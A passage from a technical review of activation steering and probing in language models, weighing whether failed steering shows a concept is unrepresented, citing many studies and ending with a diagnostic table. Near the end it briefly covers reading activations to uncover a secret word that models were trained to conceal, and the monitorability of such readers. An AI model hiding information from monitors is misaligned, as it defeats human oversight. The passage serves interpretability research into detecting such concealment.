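Steering partly worked. At the strongest setting, a difference-in-means vector between detected and missed hazards corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and undid 4 of 65 correct detections. A random vector at half that strength corrected 3 and undid 9. However, Basu and colleagues tested the vector on the same cases they used to build it, and these counts do not show whether steering caused more false alarms on harmless cases.

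The tool-use study is closer to a success for steering. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a probe predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 whether a request needed a tool, but Qwen2.5-1.5B called one in only 11% of the cases that needed it. Their method adds a steering vector once, at the end of the prompt, if a probe gives a high probability that a tool is needed, subtracts it if the probability is low, and otherwise does nothing. This raised the rate of needed calls from 11% to 35% and lowered the rate of unnecessary ones from 15% to 5%. However, the share of calls with an acceptable tool name fell from 96% to 74%.

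Adding a random vector did not increase the number of needed tool calls, so the direction mattered. Using the probe to choose when to add the vector also mattered. When Wang and colleagues added it to every request, the model made unnecessary calls in half of the cases that needed no tool.

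## Does failed steering show that the representation is missing?

Wang and colleagues got useful control over tool calls by choosing when to add a vector, without changing its direction. Someone who had tested only the constant version might have decided that the model has no usable direction for "this request needs a tool". Such a verdict rests on an argument that papers seldom write out:

1. If a model linearly represents a property, adding the property's direction to the activations changes the matching behaviour.
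2. The experimenters added the right direction, at a suitable layer, token position and strength.
3. They measured the behaviour that the property should change.
4. That behaviour did not change.
5. Therefore, the model does not linearly represent the property.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But the conclusion rules out only a linear representation, and the model may still represent the property in a non-linear form. "Did not change" also usually means "did not change significantly". The ChainSearch experiments, for example, could have missed a gain of one or two percentage points.

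### A represented property need not drive behaviour

Whether linear representation implies an effect on behaviour depends on which of Park and colleagues' senses of the term is meant. If a property counts as linearly represented only when adding a vector changes it, the implication holds by definition, but failed steering then doesn't show whether a probe can read the property. If the property only has to be readable by a linear probe, the implication is false, as the earlier example with two numbers shows. The implication can also fail because of entanglement, since steering may improve one part of a task and damage another, leaving accuracy unchanged.

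In April 2026, Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposed a way to tell in advance which represented concepts will respond to steering. The method, called the Linear Accessibility Profile, measures the accuracy of the logit lens at layer ℓ, which is the share of N prompts for which the correct next token tᵢ gets the highest score:

A_lin(ℓ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ argmaxᵥ (W · norm(hᵢ))ᵥ = tᵢ ]

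Here hᵢ is the activation for prompt i, "norm" is the model's final rescaling step, W is the matrix that turns activations into token scores, and the bracket equals 1 if the top-scoring token v is tᵢ and 0 otherwise. A_mlp is the same accuracy after a small trained network has corrected the activation. The full profile consists of A_lin, the gap between A_mlp and A_lin, and a measure of how strongly later layers amplify a small random change.

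Billa distinguishes three regimes:

- A_mlp is low. The concept is not yet in the activations, and no steering method can work.
- A_mlp is high and A_lin is low. The concept is present in a non-linear form, so difference-in-means steering fails, but non-linear methods might succeed.
- A_lin is high. The concept is aligned with the output, and difference-in-means steering works.

In Gemma-2-2B, arithmetic prompts such as "2 + 5 =" move from the second regime to the third. At layer 19, A_mlp is 0.87 and A_lin is zero. By layer 23, A_lin has risen to 0.69.

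To test the prediction, Billa built families of prompts with two possible answers each, and measured how much steering raised the probability of one answer. Across 24 families, a family's highest A_lin at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect in each of five models. Part of this correlation comes from families where both numbers are close to zero. Among families with A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. When the families differed in their number of answers and style of prompt, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant.

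The measure can also help choose a layer. Billa steered Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris at layer 22, and the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same procedure did nothing at the middle layer, where researchers often steer by default. But for geography prompts in general, the layer with the highest A_lin gave only 0.1% of the best available effect.

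The correlation is easy to explain when steering happens near the output. If the output stage were exactly linear, adding a vector d would change each token's score by the score d alone gives that token, so a vector that gives the target token a high score would promote that token.

A concept can be linear even when A_lin is low, because A_lin tests only one linear map, the model's output stage. Billa also tried the tuned lens, which first applies a learned linear correction, and at layer 22 this raised accuracy on geography from 0.26 to 0.70. Much of that information was therefore linear but lay in a direction that the output stage doesn't use. Billa also reports that a trained linear probe classified prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, while steering at early layers had no effect. This suggests that a concept can be decodable without being steerable, but the evidence is weak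 if the probe separated the same groups that Billa used for steering in the five main families, because always guessing the larger group would then have scored between 88% and 99%.

Extending the profile to reasoning is a conjecture. All the controlled tests have single-token answers, and no token's score measures whether a proof is going well. The score of a word such as "Wait" could serve as a proxy for backtracking, but the evidence doesn't fit the profile. The layer-10 vector of Ward and colleagues did not promote "wait" directly, yet it caused more backtracking than vectors from later layers that did promote it.

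### Function vectors work without pointing at the answer

Function vectors are another exception, like the backtracking vector. A function vector is the difference in means between prompts that contain worked examples of a task and prompts that do not. Adding it makes a model perform the task without examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found ten pairings of model and task where such vectors worked although the logit lens could not read the answer. When the vectors themselves were passed through the output stage, even those that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time gave high scores to fragments such as "deo" and "aber". The vectors worked best when added in early layers, while answers became readable only in much later layers.

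This contradicts the idea that a steering vector must be aligned with the output, but it doesn't contradict Billa's data. Billa's vectors contrast prompts that have one answer with prompts that have another, so they have to encode the answer. A function vector only has to trigger a computation in the later layers, which produces the answer from the word in the prompt.

The ten cases are weaker evidence that a model can be steered along something it does not represent. The logit lens failed to detect the answer, but the vector supplies the task, which a probe might well have detected. The scoring may also have widened the gap between steering accuracy and the lens results. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a vector for naming capitals reached 88% accuracy, but even in steered runs the lens detected the answer at most 7.8% of the time at any layer. Since the lens at the last layer gives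 the model's next-token scores, the likely explanation is that accuracy counted an answer anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens counted only the next one.

A trained non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In the other five it did not beat a control trained on shuffled labels. When the task was naming an object's colour, the probe had the right colour among its top ten predictions 82% to 88% of the time, which would have looked like success without the control. But the control scored 88% to 99%, because there are few common colours.

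### No single vector may suit every input

Most steering experiments add the same vector to every input, and an average effect near zero can hide large effects in both directions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) was among the first papers to measure how the effect varies between inputs. It tested steering in Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as short-sightedness and willingness to be corrected. In several sets, steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on nearly half of the inputs. Some of the variation came from the format, since a model could be easier to steer when the desired answer was labelled B than when it was labelled A, even though the labels were balanced in the vectors' training data.

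Some behaviours did not respond to steering at all. Tan and colleagues suggested that the data may have been too scarce or too poor, that the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or that what the researchers call one behaviour may be several separate ones in the model. They could not tell from their experiments which explanation was right.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined this question using 36 such datasets and Llama 2 7B. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. It was stronger and more reliable where the differences between the positive and negative activations in each training pair pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable where the positive and negative activations overlapped little along the steering vector. This seems to conflict with Bas and Novak's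 correlation of −0.05 between distance and steering success, but Braun divided the distance between the two groups by their spread, which matters if the groups overlap.

Braun also built the steering vectors from seven types of training prompt, with and without instructions and examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the prompt types worked about equally well on average and mostly worked poorly for the same behaviours. If better training prompts can't make a behaviour steerable, the cause is probably how the model represents the behaviour or the questions that define it.

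Braun concludes that a straight line poorly approximates the behaviours that are hard to steer. This may be right, but Braun did not test it with a non-linear classifier. Linear classifiers completely separated the positive and negative activations even for these behaviours, but this was nearly guaranteed. Each classifier was fitted to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each, and with more dimensions than activations, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of the data it was fitted to. Showing whether the behaviours were linearly decodable would have required testing the classifiers on new activations.

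Steering could be this erratic even if every concept were a direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption that concepts are directions but drops the assumption that independent concepts are perpendicular. For a given input, the paper defines an axis from the current activation to one that would express the concept fluently. A general-purpose steering vector has a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can help or hinder the concept depending on its direction, and the directions that help differ between inputs.

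They prove that the axis alone does not reveal the helpful region if there are more concepts than dimensions. For example, suppose three concepts in two dimensions have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) between two activations could be one unit of each of the first two concepts, or one unit of the third alone. How the input responds depends on which mixture it is, and we can't determine that from the difference.

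Gao and colleagues tested this on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Inputs with similar axes did not need similar steering strengths for the concept to appear (correlation of −0.034 in Gemma). Shrinking the perpendicular part delayed the concept's appearance but kept the text coherent at higher strengths. A noisy estimate of when the concept appears would also produce a near-zero correlation, so that result only modestly supports the cylinder. But if they are right, no single vector can be "the right direction", even for a perfectly linear concept.

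Whether steering works also depends on its strength. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. A much higher strength moved nearly all of them, but the text often became incoherent or strayed from the topic. In the medical study, Liu found no correlation between the probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002).

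### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

A difference in means is only one way to choose a vector. The most direct way to find a constant vector that improves reasoning, if one exists, is to train only the vector, rewarding the model for right answers. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* did this with one vector per layer in four base models. On GSM8K and MATH, the vectors matched or exceeded full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights.

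In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) then investigated what such vectors do. They also trained vectors at one layer at a time. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, with sampling at a temperature of 1 except in the greedy decoding column.

| Model | No vector | No vector, greedy | Best single layer | All layers | Full fine-tuning |
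|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 24.8 | 40.1 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 21.5 | 24.7 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

A single constant vector thus recovered most of the gain from full training. But the greedy column shows that just making the unsteered model's word choice less random gives 9.8 of the 14.7 points that full training adds for Llama, and 10.5 of the 29.5 points for Qwen. Training, with or without vectors, probably works partly by making the model choose its words less randomly.

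The last-layer vector in Qwen mainly raises the probability that the response begins with "To", as in "To solve this problem". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt instead of using the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama, the favoured opening was "Step". The vector one layer earlier also promotes words such as "calculations" over "solution", along with line breaks and Python comment symbols.

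Vectors in the middle layers worked best, but it is still unclear what they encode. When the effect of an earlier vector reaches a later layer, it is nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there, so the earlier vector doesn't simply turn into the later one. The model can therefore reach a similar gain in several ways. The direction at a given layer still matters, because vectors that the researchers forced to be perpendicular to the originals at layers 14 and 15 did worse.

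These results show that constant vectors can improve reasoning, and how much a failed search with differences in means can miss. In ChainSearch, direct optimisation was limited because the vector could not change the search that preceded the answer. Here the model writes its own attempts with the vector applied, so the vector can increase the reward by changing how the model works. Nobody has yet reported a vector of this kind for ChainSearch, which would be a fairer test than the earlier ones.

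But this kind of success is weak evidence that a model represents the quality of its reasoning. Starting an answer with "To" makes a worked solution more likely, whether or not the model estimates how well the solution is going. To connect the trained vectors with such an estimate, researchers would have to show that the positions of activations along them separate good attempts from bad ones at the same problem.

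### Raising confidence and supplying a step are different demands

Steering can also appear to fail because the experimenter measured the wrong outcome. Steering along the value axis in Qwen3-8B controlled backtracking and stated confidence, but someone who measured only accuracy might have concluded that steering had failed.

It is much harder for a vector to supply a correct step, because the right step differs between questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas show how much this matters. They copied activations from the model's chain of thought into a run without reasoning. For each question, they averaged the activations that made the model answer correctly and subtracted half the average of those that did not. They then rotated the activation at the end of the prompt to point in the resulting direction. Finally, they repeated the test using the average of these directions over all questions in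 a task.

| Model | Immediate answer | Chain of thought | Direction for each question | Average direction for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 69 | 85 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52 | 77 | 86 | 50 |

The figures are average accuracies in per cent over 25 tasks. Steering with the averaged direction did not improve accuracy, even on the questions used to compute it. A researcher who had tried only that vector would have had a good probe but found no effect from steering, much as in the medical study.

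Choosing the activations that work requires the answer key, so the individual directions were selected to produce the right answer. On true-or-false questions, they may do little more than push the model towards the right word, and Llama wrote only three tokens on average for Boolean expressions. On GSM8K it wrote out short calculations, averaging 39 tokens, so there the direction seems to set off a computation. The method does not yet help with new questions. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict the direction from the prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of immediate answers.

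Gains in accuracy from steering can mislead too. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, built vectors by contrasting correctly answered examples with either wrong answers or strings of 75 random characters. Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K improved when they applied the vector with a negative sign, which seems to mean steering away from successful reasoning. The sign may be meaningless, because their main method, principal component analysis, finds an axis but does not identify which end corresponds to successful reasoning. But accuracy also rose and fell erratically as they varied the strength, and a vector built from random strings may capture little more than the difference between text and gibberish. Some strengths will do better than others by chance, so a gain at the best one does not show that the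 vector represents good reasoning.

### What would count as evidence of absence

Failed steering is still some evidence that the representation is missing. Suppose an experimenter starts with a 50% probability that a model represents a property linearly, and that steering fails for 70% of properties represented this way and 95% of the others. The 70% figure is plausible given the results for concrete concepts. One failure then lowers the probability of a linear representation from 50% to 42%. Ten independent failures would lower it to under 5%, but repeated attempts are seldom independent. A single flaw in the labels could have spoiled all 29 configurations in the medical study.

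A failed probe is better evidence that a representation is missing than failed steering is, because a probe tests for the information directly. For example, if a linear probe scores an AUROC of 0.50 on 200 positive and 200 negative new cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.56, so it is very unlikely that the probe separates the cases well. A probe on another layer or token, or one trained with a better label, might still work. In the Othello network, linear probes worked much better when pieces were labeled as the current player's or the opponent's than when they were labeled black or white.

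If non-linear readers fail too, that is stronger evidence that the representation is missing. But their success is less informative than a linear reader's, because a powerful reader may compute the property itself instead of finding it in the model. In Billa's experiments, the small network named the correct continuation of most sequences, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", from the first layers of Gemma-2-2B. The model has hardly begun processing the prompt by then, so the network had probably learned for itself what follows "Wednesday".

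A newer method of reading activations translates them into ordinary text, so researchers don't have to choose a label in advance. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the first model when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that comparing the two activations helps check how much of the original the description retains.

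Tools that read a model's activations can find information that the model doesn't report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about activations placed in its prompt. In principle, one could ask it whether a solution has gone wrong.

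*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applies autoencoders to differences between activations, which is closer to what steering uses. It compares models trained to conceal a secret word with the original versions. The autoencoders' descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the models but missed it for the rest, although the training had put it there. This shows directly that a method for reading activations can miss information that is present. The same technique could describe a difference-in-means vector for correct reasoning, to help show whether it encodes correctness, length or confidence.

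Success with a text reader doesn't settle whether the model represents reasoning quality either. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the reader's training starts from summaries of the text that precedes each activation. A reader that can reconstruct a faulty proof from an activation might detect the fault itself. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found evidence that, more generally, descriptions can draw on the describing model's own processing instead of that of the model under study.

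The evidence that a representation is missing is strongest when three conditions hold. First, linear, non-linear and text-based readers all fail on new cases, at many layers and tokens and with more than one definition of the property. Second, the same readers succeed on a comparable property that researchers have planted in the model. Third, there is a reason to expect the representation to be missing, for example because the problem is far beyond the model's ability or because the property depends on what the model would have done under a different prompt. Even then, absence is an inference to the best explanation, because no finite set of readers covers every way a network could encode something.

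The table gives the most plausible explanation for each pattern of results. These explanations apply when researchers test probes on new cases with controls for length, and compare steering and erasure with suitable random directions. Erasure results need particular caution because a model may hold the same information along other directions, as Ying and colleagues found for truth.

| Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Steering | Erasure | Plausible explanations |
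|---|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | changes the intended behaviour | weakens that behaviour | The model uses a linear representation of the property. |
| succeeds | succeeds | no effect | no effect | Later layers do not use the direction, or they use copies of the information along other directions. |
| succeeds | succeeds | damages the output | damages the output | The direction is entangled with the task, or the steering is too strong. |
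| succeeds | succeeds | changes confidence or length, but not accuracy | similar changes | The direction represents confidence or effort, or it tracks correctness but lacks the missing step. |
| succeeds | succeeds | works only with a different vector for each input | little effect from removing the shared direction | The shared signal is real, but the useful information is specific to each input. |
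| succeeds only on data like its training data | same | no effect | no effect | The probe reads something that accompanies the property in that dataset. |
| fails | succeeds | no effect | no effect | The representation is non-linear, the label is wrong for a linear probe, or the probe computes the property itself. |
| fails | fails | changes the intended behaviour | no effect | The vector acts by another route, such as setting off a task or favouring an opening word. |
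| fails | fails | no effect | no direction to erase | The property may be absent, or the experiment used the wrong label, layer or token, or too few cases. |
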